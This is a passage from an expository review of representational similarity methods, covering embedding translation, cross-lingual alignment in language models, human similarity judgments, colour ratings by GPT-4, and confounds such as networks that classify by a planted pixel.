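Newer embedding models give a vector to a whole passage of text, so that search engines can find passages on similar subjects. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the spaces of such models without any paired examples. They trained their program, vec2vec, on vectors for a million passages from each model, with no passages in common. Like the earlier method, it uses discriminators. It is also trained to return a vector to its starting point after translating it there and back, and to preserve the dot products between the vectors of different passages.

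When vec2vec translated the vectors of new passages from the same source, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one 82% to 100% of the time. Some of these results are unimpressive, because three of the models descend from the same network, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. Between models with different origins, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but vec2vec still usually scored above 90%.

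The translation method did less well on unfamiliar material. Accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. In one of the two cases that scored 1%, the translated vectors still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct ones. This is probably because one model's vectors point in broadly similar directions, so even the vector for a wrong passage is close to the correct one. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

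### Shared spaces inside language models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models of nine languages, each trained on a single language. This ruled out joint training, which could explain a common space in a multilingual model. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and compared the models' activity with CKA. The average score over the 36 pairs of languages was 0.78, against 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences. For matching words within the sentences, it was 0.38, against 0.03.

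The match was closer for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and differences in grammar were the best single predictor of the score. The sentences were translations of each other, so grammar should have made little difference if CKA measured only shared meaning. Some of the common structure may be grammatical. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that four models use shared mechanisms across fifteen languages for tasks such as making verbs agree with their subjects.

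Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's states. They fitted a rotation to translated sentences, then took activity from the English model as it completed a sentence about a capital city. They rotated this activity and inserted it into the German model as it completed a sentence about a different capital. In most cases the German model then gave the capital from the English sentence. This is stronger evidence than a high CKA because it shows that the German model's readout works on the rotated state much as it does on the model's own states. Successful decoding would not show this because, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out, information can be easy to decode from a model's states even if the model doesn't use it.

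In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment within one multilingual model, EuroLLM. For example, they averaged the activity for "mill" from prompts in several languages and inserted it while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model answers *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted activity has changed the concept without changing the language. For most pairs of languages, inserting the averaged activity worked at least as well as asking for the translation directly, even early in training.

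EuroLLM's training data includes translated texts, so a shared space is less surprising in EuroLLM than in Zhou and colleagues' models. Körner and colleagues also checked by hand and found that some apparent improvements were only changes in behaviour. Without the inserted activity, the model sometimes copied words that look the same in both languages, such as French *coin* (corner), instead of translating them.

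### Why translation is a stronger test

A few large clusters can produce a high correlation, but they aren't enough for accurate translation. Suppose 200,000 words fall into 1,000 topics of 200 words each. A map that always found the right topic but chose a word at random within it would be right only 0.5% of the time. Conneau and colleagues' score of 82% therefore requires the word spaces to match in fine detail.

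The map is not flexible enough to produce such a score by chance. An orthogonal map in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free parameters, while a dictionary of 5,000 words has 1.5 million coordinates to fit. The test words are also not in the dictionary.

Two word spaces can also match well when the correlation between them is modest. Vulić and colleagues measured the correlation between similarities among common English words and similarities among their Spanish translations, a method close to RSA. The correlation was only 0.65, yet a map fitted to 1,000 known translation pairs scored 0.73 on their translation test. A translation test therefore gives better evidence about particular words, but it still only compares two sets of vectors.

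### Is sameness of use enough?

Some philosophers would say that matching word spaces are almost enough to show shared meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On such a theory, two words with the same role in their languages have the same meaning. Matching positions in two word spaces are good evidence of similar roles, since the positions summarise thousands of facts about how people combine the words.

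A corpus records only part of a word's use. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls "slab" and an assistant brings one. Bringing the slab is part of how they use the word, and a word embedding has no information about it. A use theorist can therefore accept that two words have matching vectors and still ask whether people do the same things with them.

Other philosophers think that meaning also includes reference, the things a word stands for, and that a word's use in text doesn't determine its reference. British and American speakers both write about robins with red breasts that nest in gardens and eat worms, but they are writing about different species. An alignment of British and American corpora would probably pair "robin" with "robin", although a large enough corpus might reveal differences, such as the British robin's appearance on Christmas cards. Hilary Putnam removed such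 differences in a 1975 thought experiment about a distant planet where people use the word "water" just as we do, for a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical composition. He argued that their word refers to that liquid and ours to H₂O.

Words can also have the same reference but different uses. January is hot in Australia and cold in Britain. If one corpus consisted only of Australian weather reports and the other only of British ones, the best alignment would probably pair Australian "January" with British "July".

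The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its current stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "is the same as". If she translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers fit the "part" translation too. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit everything speakers are disposed to say.

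Word vectors contain much less information than Quine's linguist has, since she at least sees the rabbit. If "gavagai" occurred among other words exactly as "rabbit" does in English, the two vectors would match perfectly under all three translations. But it is hard to use Quine's argument to show that the vectors miss a hidden fact about reference, because he denied that there is any such fact. He also thought that the same problem arises between two speakers of English. If we are nevertheless willing to say that two English speakers both mean rabbits by "rabbit", his argument gives us no special reason to doubt a translation from Spanish.

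The robins are a more practical problem because we know how the two birds differ and how to check. A photograph of each bird would show that the two words refer to different species, whereas no photograph could distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts.

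## What does agreement with human similarity judgments show?

A word's vector may not distinguish a British robin from an American one, but someone who has seen both birds can. Researchers therefore often compare a network's distances with people's judgments of how alike things are. People see and handle the objects they judge, so their judgments seem a better standard than another network's distances. Their value as a standard depends on how researchers collect them and on where the network got its structure.

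### How do researchers collect judgments?

The simplest method is to ask people to rate the similarity of every pair. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* uses 100 images, which make 4,950 pairs, and averages three to six people's ratings of each pair on a scale from 0 to 6. If 6 means most alike, subtracting each average from 6 gives an RDM. The work grows quickly with the number of items, and 1,854 objects make more than 1.7 million pairs.

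Arranging items on a screen is faster. In *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain*, 32 people dragged 49 images around a circular arena according to how similar their shapes were. One arrangement of all 49 gives 1,176 distances. But no more than three points on a flat screen can all be equally far apart, so someone who finds four objects equally different can't show this. Asking for several arrangements of smaller groups reduces the problem.

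In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the others. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses this task with pictures from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object and 26,107 photographs. There are about a billion possible triples of objects, so even 4.7 million judgments cover less than 0.5% of them, and researchers use a model to fill in the rest. The model gives each object i a list of non-negative numbers, xᵢ. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is

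exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

If the dot product is 2 for dog and cat and 0 for either of them with lorry, people should reject the lorry about 79% of the time. The similarity of two objects is the average probability that people keep them together, taken across all possible third objects. Their distance in the RDM is one minus this similarity. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a version that describes each object with numbers on 66 dimensions. Many of these are easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", "red" and "round".

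Researchers can also measure similarity without asking people to judge it. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people looked for the one different object in an array, and the distance between two objects was 1 divided by the search time. Search times from two halves of the group correlated at 0.91 across 496 pairs, so the measure is reliable. Like the response times in Cutzu and Edelman's experiments, search times depend less on what people take the word "similar" to mean than explicit judgments do.

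### The task and the comparison set

An RDM from the odd-one-out task depends on which other objects are in the set. Suppose people always keep a dog and a dolphin together when the third object is a vehicle, but pick the dolphin as the odd one out when the third object is another land mammal. If the other objects are ten vehicles, the distance between dog and dolphin, measured as the proportion of triplets in which people separate them, is 0. If the other objects are five vehicles and five land mammals, the distance is 0.5, even though people's judgment of any given triplet is the same.

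The set of items also affects which dimensions researchers find. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the task to 600 photographs of materials and derived 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments. One was "repetitive", which would be of little use for distinguishing objects such as dogs and lorries.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that how similar two things seem depends on the other options people are given. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two of the three countries were the same for both groups, and the third was different.

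| Countries offered | Sweden | Hungary | The other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. They group Austria with Sweden when Poland is on the list and with Hungary when Norway is. But some people who would otherwise have chosen Sweden might also have chosen Norway instead. In the second group of participants, 40% chose Sweden or Norway, compared with 49% who chose Sweden in the first, a difference of about three people.

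Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated these explanations by also asking people to rank the options. Norway can take first choices from Sweden without affecting whether people rank Sweden above Hungary. In larger samples, they reproduced Tversky's pattern of choices, with an average effect of 4.75%. Once they excluded vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect. The comparison set therefore changes people's choices, and any RDM computed from them, but the study provides little evidence that it changes how similar things look.

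The wording of the question can also affect people's judgments. When Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. People know more about the Germanies, so they can think of more shared features and more differences. An RDM based on judgments of difference is therefore not always the reverse of a table of similarities. The discrepancy is usually small, though. For 21 other pairs of countries, ratings of similarity and difference correlated at −0.98.

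### Is judged similarity a distance?

Judgments like those about North Korea and China can't be ordinary distances, because they depend on the order of the comparison. To test for this asymmetry, Tversky had two groups of 77 students rate the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order reversed for one group. On average, the students gave higher ratings when the better-known country came second.

He found the same asymmetry in errors. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash up in turn, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and said whether the letters were the same. They wrongly said "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

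The asymmetry in ratings does not appear reliably. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tested 84 students with pairs of animals and countries. In the version closest to Tversky's, the average rating for animals was 4.88 out of 9 in both directions, and for countries it was 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. They found asymmetric ratings only when the same people rated both directions. The result for errors is better evidence, since people trying to spot a difference have no reason to favour one direction.

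Similarity judgments can also break the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba geographically and Cuba was similar to Russia politically, but Jamaica and Russia are not at all alike. If the dissimilarity is 2 for each of the first two pairs and 9 for Jamaica and Russia, no three points can have those distances, because 9 is more than 2 plus 2.

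An RDM has only one entry per pair, so it can't show asymmetries in similarity judgments. Even a perfect match between a network's RDM and people's judgments is therefore a match with a simplified version of those judgments. The states behind the judgments may still have ordinary, symmetric distances, because the asymmetry could come from a comparison process that gives one item more weight than the other.

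### Individual brains and individual judgments

Most studies average judgments across people, but people differ. Charest and colleagues (2014) scanned 20 people on two days while they looked at photographs of objects. Some photographs were unfamiliar and others came from the participant's own life (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, *Do you see what I see*, 2014).

A correlation between brain distances and similarity judgments could reflect only what people have in common. To test for individual differences, researchers check whether a person's brain distances predict her own judgments better than they predict other people's. If the correlation is 0.30 with her own judgments and 0.20 with other people's, the difference of 0.10 reflects something specific to her.

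Charest and colleagues found that each person's geometry was stable across the two days and differed from other people's, both in early visual cortex and inferotemporal (IT) cortex. The IT geometry predicted perceived similarity in general. For the personal photographs, it also predicted how each person's judgments differed from other people's. But different people's photographs also differ visually, so this result might not be due entirely to what the objects meant to their owners.

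*Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports a similar result for 23 people and 40 ordinary objects, in two regions of the temporal lobe involved in both memory and perception. The participants all judged the same objects, so differences among the pictures can't explain the match between each person's brain activity and their own judgments. Han and Bonner (2025) found that individual differences in brain activity while people watched films also predicted their later behaviour.

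Agreement with human similarity judgments is one of the better reasons to think that the geometry of a person's brain activity is connected with how things seem to that person. It is weaker evidence that the geometry matches the relations among the objects themselves. If two people arrange the same 40 objects differently by similarity, their arrangements can't both exactly match a single set of relations among the objects. Yet the distances between each person's brain activity patterns may match that person's own judgments equally well, including any mistakes.

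### Training vision models on judgments

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human similarity judgments to change networks as well as to assess them. They fitted a linear map plus a constant shift to a trained vision model's patterns, so that the resulting distances predicted which of three THINGS images people would pick as the odd one out. This "teacher" matched people's choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits the score to about 66.7%.

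They then used the teacher to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into clusters. They drew triples of photographs from the clusters, usually with two more closely related than the third, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each choice. They then trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities.

To test the results, they collected new human judgments, called Levels, for three kinds of triple. The table gives the percentage of triples on which the models made the same choice as most people.

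| What the choice depends on | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences between categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Which item is outside the category | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

A model can score above the level of human agreement without judging similarity better than people do. If 60% of people choose a fern and 40% a lizard, a model that chooses the fern agrees with the majority every time, while a randomly chosen person does so 60% of the time.

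A model can distinguish categories well without capturing the relations among them. Before the new training, the image classifier ViT-B got at least 82% of the choices at category boundaries right, but did little better than chance on broad differences. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it placed lizards near other animals.

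Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the models to have a human-like structure, so the higher scores after training are poor evidence that the models arrived at it independently. Results on other tasks are more informative. When the models had to learn categories from one labelled photograph per category, training on human judgments improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. On a set of photographs that often mislead vision models, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. So human judgments contain information useful for classifying new images. But people also defined the categories in these tests, so the benefit may partly come from learning which distinctions people like to draw.

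### Colour

Colour is a useful test case because people's judgments of it have a rich structure, and a model trained only on text has received no visual input. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.8 between people's similarity ratings for 23 colours and a language model's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) extended this to 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each pair of colours as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue (FF0000 is pure red), and asked them to rate the pair's dissimilarity from 0 to 7.

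They first correlated the RDMs and then tried to match the colours without labels. If people's distances are 0.3 for red and orange, 0.8 for orange and blue, and 0.9 for red and blue, and a model's distances are 0.8 for X and Y, 0.3 for X and Z, and 0.9 for Y and Z, then X must be orange, Y blue and Z red. With 93 colours, a program has to search for the matching that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

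where D and D′ are the two RDMs and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching colour i in one with colour k in the other. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. They used the labels only afterwards, to count correct matches. Guessing would get about 1% right.

| Compared with people with typical vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
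|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour difference | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's result is impressive because broad groups such as "reds" and "blues" would not be enough to identify 85 of 93 colours. GPT-4 also can't have relied only on the two simple formulas.

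The low match rates are harder to interpret. Suppose eight hues are evenly spaced around a circle. Turning the circle by one step keeps every distance the same but pairs each hue with its neighbour, so two identical structures could have a match rate of zero. Matching works only if the structure is irregular enough to rule out such alternative pairings. The gap between 91% and 4% therefore exaggerates the difference between GPT-4 and LAB, whose correlations with people are much closer.

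It is also unclear how much of this structure a model can learn from text alone. GPT-4's training may have included images, and it was probably a larger model than GPT-3.5, so comparing the two doesn't show whether images or size explains the difference. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour instead of colour codes matched people's judgments slightly less well.

### Colour or talk about colour?

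Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of colour similarity with people's, much as Shepard and Chipman compared sets of similarity ratings for the shapes of US states. They acknowledge that GPT-4's internal representations of colour may differ from people's. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can produce ratings with the same similarity structure as human ratings, but it doesn't show which internal states carry that structure.

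The colour-blind participants look at the same surfaces as everyone else, but their ratings have a different structure, so the typical structure must depend partly on having typical eyes. GPT-4 has no eyes, so it presumably learned the structure from what people with typical vision write, and perhaps from images they made. The participants were English speakers, and English speakers probably wrote most of the training text, which may have improved the match.

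Learning a structure from testimony doesn't settle what the structure is about, so GPT-4's states could be about colours and not only about what people say. Someone blind from birth can learn from others that orange is more like red than like blue, and her belief is about colours. She can also ask sighted people to sort her clothes and find out when she is wrong.

The answer also depends on what colours are. Some philosophers hold that colours are ways in which surfaces reflect light. On this view, people can be wrong about how similar two colours are, and matching their judgments may mean copying their errors. Others hold that to be red is to look red to typical viewers. If so, typical viewers' judgments largely determine which colours are similar, and matching those judgments is close to matching the facts.

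A better test would use cases where people's similarity judgments don't match the actual similarity of the surfaces. Under the yellow light of a sodium street lamp, people may say that a blue car and a grey car are the same colour. A system that represents only what people say should treat the cars as alike whenever people say they are, whereas a system that represents the cars' colours should distinguish them once it has evidence of the lighting, and should act on the difference if its task is to find the blue car.

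### From judgments to the world

Agreement with human similarity judgments shows that a network resembles people in how it relates the items, whether those are colours or lizards. It supports a claim about what the network's states represent in the world only if the judgments track relations among the objects and the network has its structure because of those same relations.

The first condition is easiest to check when researchers know how the objects differ, as Cutzu and Edelman did with their computer-generated animals. Many everyday judgments may not meet it. Someone might judge her dog and her bicycle to be similar because both remind her of a particular summer. A network that reproduced this judgment would match hers without matching any relation between dogs and bicycles that other people could measure.

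The second condition can fail even when the judgments are accurate. People group lizards with dogs because both are animals. A network might group them because photographers tend to blur the background behind animals, and its groupings would match people's on ordinary photographs. They would differ for a picture of a lizard in front of a sharply focused hedge, or of a teapot in front of a blurred one.

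Networks trained on human judgments are an intermediate case. Those judgments caused the networks' structure, so if the judgments track which things are animals, the networks' distances indirectly do too. How far a network goes beyond imitation depends on how it treats objects that people have misjudged. Researchers could train a network on judgments from people who mistook a stick insect for a twig, then give it footage of the insect walking. If the network only copied the judgments, it would still place the insect among the twigs.

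## Can systems that encode different features have the same geometry?

A network that grouped photographs of animals by their blurred backgrounds would agree with people about most of the photographs, even though people group them by the animals. Researchers have built networks with this kind of fault to see how closely their geometry can match that of a normal network or a brain. Others have found networks that do a task equally well but have different geometries. In both cases the question is which features a system encodes, meaning which features of a stimulus, such as its colour, the system's activity depends on.

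### Birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, start with a mathematical example. Each object is a point x with two coordinates, and two systems turn these points into patterns. In system 1, the dot product of the patterns for objects x and y is

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

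which depends only on the distance between the points. In system 2, it is the cosine of the angle between x and y, which ignores how far each point is from the origin. The table shows both dot products for typical members of four categories, with σ = 5.

| Objects | Distance between points | Dot product in system 1 | Dot product in system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (1, 8) and bicycle (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
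| Dog (1, 1) and aeroplane (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Two birds have a dot product close to 1 in both systems, so a set of 50 birds and 50 bicycles gives the systems very similar geometries. A set of dogs and aeroplanes does not, because a typical dog and a typical aeroplane lie in the same direction from the origin and system 2 can't distinguish them. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect, and they call the way the score depends on the stimuli a modulation effect.

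To produce a mimic effect, a confounding feature must vary with the categories, and categories that differ more in that feature must also differ more in the feature it is confounded with. For example, a system that encodes only shininess would match one that encodes only shape if shiny things were mostly round, like balloons and light bulbs, and dull things had other shapes, like dogs.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

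Dujmović and colleagues then trained an image classifier called VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. They measured the distances between the categories in the network's last convolutional layer, then added one coloured pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the photograph's category. In one version of the photographs, the distances between the ten positions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the network's distances between the categories. In two other versions, the correlation was near zero or negative.

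Networks trained on the marked photographs classified them perfectly but were close to chance on unmarked ones, so they relied on the pixel. The original network did equally well on both. Yet when the pixel positions followed the original network's geometry, the RSA score between it and a pixel network was close to the noise ceiling, about as high as the score between two normal networks. The other two placements gave much lower scores, and all three pixel networks scored low on unmarked photographs.

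Two further experiments used existing brain recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex.

| Compared with | Mark in the images | How the researchers chose its position | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal VGG-16 | 1 pixel | To fit the network's distances | Near the noise ceiling |
| Monkey IT cortex | Patch of 5 × 5 pixels | To fit the monkeys' distances | Not significantly different from a normal network's (p = 0.38) |
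| Human IT cortex | 1 pixel | To follow the hierarchy of categories | Not significantly different from a normal network's (p = 0.65) |

The first two results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers fitted the positions to the geometry they wanted to match. The experiments still show that training preserved the distances between the positions, when it could have scrambled them. The comparison with the normal network also used only the five most typical images from each category, which probably made the clusters tighter.

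The human experiment is more worrying for users of RSA because it involved no fitting to brain data. It used the 92 pictures from the well-known comparison of humans and monkeys. Dujmović and colleagues put the pixels for animate things near each other and away from those for inanimate things, with faces and bodies in smaller groups. Placing the pixels at random gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that differs more between animals and artefacts than among animals could produce a similar match, and texture and colour plausibly do.

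However, the people and monkeys had seen the pictures without the marks, whereas in an ordinary RSA study both systems respond to the same images. The experiments therefore show that a network can match a brain while using a feature the brain never received, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Dujmović and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that confounds produced any published result.

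### Do the pixel networks have different content?

Systems that encode different features can still have the same content. A mercury thermometer and a bimetallic strip work differently, but both represent temperature. Someone could likewise say that the normal network and the pixel networks all represent categories such as "dog" but use different cues.

On that reading, though, the distances probably don't give the states their content, because the networks whose pixels were in unrelated positions labelled the marked photographs just as well. If the distances represented positions in the picture rather than similarity between the categories, they could be accurate in all the pixel networks. The RSA score is the same on both readings.

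A pixel network's geometry matches the normal network's on marked photographs but not on unmarked ones. This is a problem for a philosopher who thinks that relations among states fix their content, and who might say that networks with the same geometry therefore share content by definition. On that view, whether the two networks' states for "dog" have the same content would depend on which photographs a researcher chose for the comparison.

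### Would richer stimuli remove the confound?

Using many images is not enough by itself to make a mimic effect unlikely, though defenders of RSA can argue that a large and varied set is. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the monkey comparison with all 3,200 images, or about 5.1 million pairs, instead of averages for eight categories. The network with fitted patches still matched the monkeys and scored higher than the normal network.

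Using more varied objects helps only if it makes the features less correlated. Suppose half the objects in a large set are shiny and half are dull, and half are round and half are jagged. One system encodes only shininess and another only shape. If a proportion q of the objects break the rule that shiny objects are round and dull ones are jagged, the correlation between the systems' RDMs is (1 − 2q)².

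| Objects that break the rule | Correlation between the RDMs |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.00 |

These figures are the same for 1,000 objects and for 100,000. Adding more photographs from the same source makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates.

Photographs of natural scenes are a poor source of exceptions. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that the amount of fine and coarse detail in such images varies with how far away things look and what category they belong to. It suggests instead creating stimuli on which two models disagree as much as possible. The defenders' reply therefore works for stimuli designed to separate particular features, but neither it nor statistical correction for known confounds rules out features that no one has thought of.

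### Equal accuracy without similar geometry

Shkolnikov (2026) compared image models by how well a simple linear readout, called a probe, could estimate the bend of each finger in photographs of hands. Only the probe was trained, while the models were kept frozen. Each model's accuracy was the probe's R², the share of the variation in the angles that it predicted. Across the 28 possible pairs of eight models, a pair's CKA had no detectable relation to the difference in the two models' accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.03, p = 0.88).

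| Pair | CKA | Difference in R² |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 and CLIP | 0.41 | 0.008 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.033 |

Shkolnikov suggests a partial explanation. The probe estimates only five numbers, one per finger, from patterns across 1,024 units, so it can succeed with many different geometries. For example, suppose each of two networks has one unit that carries a finger's angle, with a variance of 1, and another whose activity is unrelated to the angle or to the other network, with a variance of 4. A probe can recover the angle equally well from both networks, but their CKA is 1/17, or about 0.06.

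The study is weaker evidence against a general link between geometry and function. The 28 pairs come from eight models, so they are not independent. The five most accurate models had R² values between 0.547 and 0.559, which left little difference in R² for CKA to predict. Two models with the same R² can also make different errors.

### Turning a ring of neurons

Systems with similar functions can have different geometries, even when they have only four neurons. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four neurons with preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

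If the neurons prefer east, north, west and south, a stimulus in the east evokes (1, 0, 0, 0) and one in the north evokes (0, 1, 0, 0). The responses to any two of the four directions are 1.41 apart. If we turn every preferred direction by 45 degrees, east evokes (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and north evokes (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The response to north is now 1 from the response to east but still 1.41 from the response to south. The CKA between the two codes is 0.82 for these four stimuli, although a suitable linear readout recovers every direction perfectly from either code.

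The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. An animal that needed to distinguish only the compass points in noisy conditions would do better with the first code. But if an animal has no such need, it is hard to see why turning the neurons should change what their states represent about north and south.

### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic about similarity between networks. They develop an idea called contravariance, which is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so networks that succeed should resemble each other. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant shift relates the final layers of two networks, then in earlier layers the individual units match one to one, apart from scale. The theorem has three main conditions:

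- The final layers must match in this way to begin with.
- Every layer must be minimal, with no redundant units.
- The weights must not belong to an exceptional set, which weights chosen at random would have no chance of hitting.

A related theorem assumes a match at two neighbouring layers and covers only units that the task uses. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive. The task uses such a unit only if some stimuli push its input above zero, others push it below, and the next layer responds to its output. A harder task requires more units that meet these conditions.

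Even a one-to-one match between units does not guarantee a high RSA or CKA score, because duplicate units change both scores. Yamins and Nayebi show that the similarities in each network divide into a core, which agrees between networks that meet certain conditions, and a remainder that comes from copying and rescaling. The remainder can dominate the raw score, but researchers can remove it before comparing the networks.

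Brains and large models may not share a core, since brains are unlikely to be minimal. Duplicate units may also matter. If each copy has its own noise, averaging nine of them cuts the noise to a third, which helps any readout that has to work quickly. Yamins and Nayebi also predict that among networks that perform well, linear regression fits should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. An earlier study found the opposite, which they attribute to its many poorly performing networks, so the prediction still needs a direct test.

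Contravariance also doesn't make a high RSA score reliable evidence that two systems encode the same features. The theorems derive matching inner states from matching outputs, so they don't imply that networks with matching inner states do the same task. The planted pixels made classification easy, and an easy task has many solutions.

### Why do some features dominate a geometry?

If a system encodes several features, the distances between its activity patterns depend mostly on the features that account for most of the variance in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether these features also matter most to what a network does. They trained small networks to take a list of 32 binary digits and output both the value of one particular digit and whether four other digits contained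 an odd number of ones. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, including for new lists.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5%. RSA exaggerates a gap like this. If the easy feature accounted for ten times as much variance as the hard one, and nothing else varied, the network's squared distances would correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that encoded only the easy feature and at 0.10 with those of one that encoded only the hard feature.

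In comparisons between trained networks, those that did both tasks looked very similar to those that did only the easy one and very different from those that did only the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on several hard tasks, the networks matched one another less well than they matched networks that had learned easy tasks from the same inputs. If agreement among the hard-task networks were used as the noise ceiling, a network that couldn't do any of their tasks would exceed it.

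Part of the reason is that features a network learns early tend to keep more of the variance. Training on the hard task first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

Another reason is that there are more ways to compute a complex feature than a simple one. Suppose a network must compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Network 1 has a unit for "at least one is on" and a unit for "both are on", and subtracts the second from the first. Network 2 has a unit for "only the first is on" and a unit for "only the second is on", and adds them.

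| Inputs compared | Squared distance in network 1 | Squared distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks always give the same answer, but their squared distances correlate at −1. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard task first and also counted the variance from every combination of the inputs relevant to that task, the gap between the easy and hard features disappeared.

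The features with little variance still affected the network's output. Shifting the activity along the direction for either feature reversed that feature's output without changing the other's, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. So variance is a poor guide to the function of a network's states.

Easy features don't always dominate. In one experiment with images, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in networks with connections that skip layers. A match between systems can also involve many dimensions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the similarities of objects for people and for VGG-16. It took 40 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in this match, so the match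 did not come entirely from a few shared features, which the correlation alone could not show.

### The same distances, spread differently

Two systems can also have the same distances between patterns but distribute them differently over their units. Suppose two units both respond to four stimuli with activities of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Either unit alone contains the whole geometry, apart from scale. If we rotate the patterns by 45 degrees, one unit responds with 0, 1.41, 2.83 and 5.66 and the other always responds with 0. The distances haven't changed, but a readout connected only to the second unit now receives no information about the stimuli.

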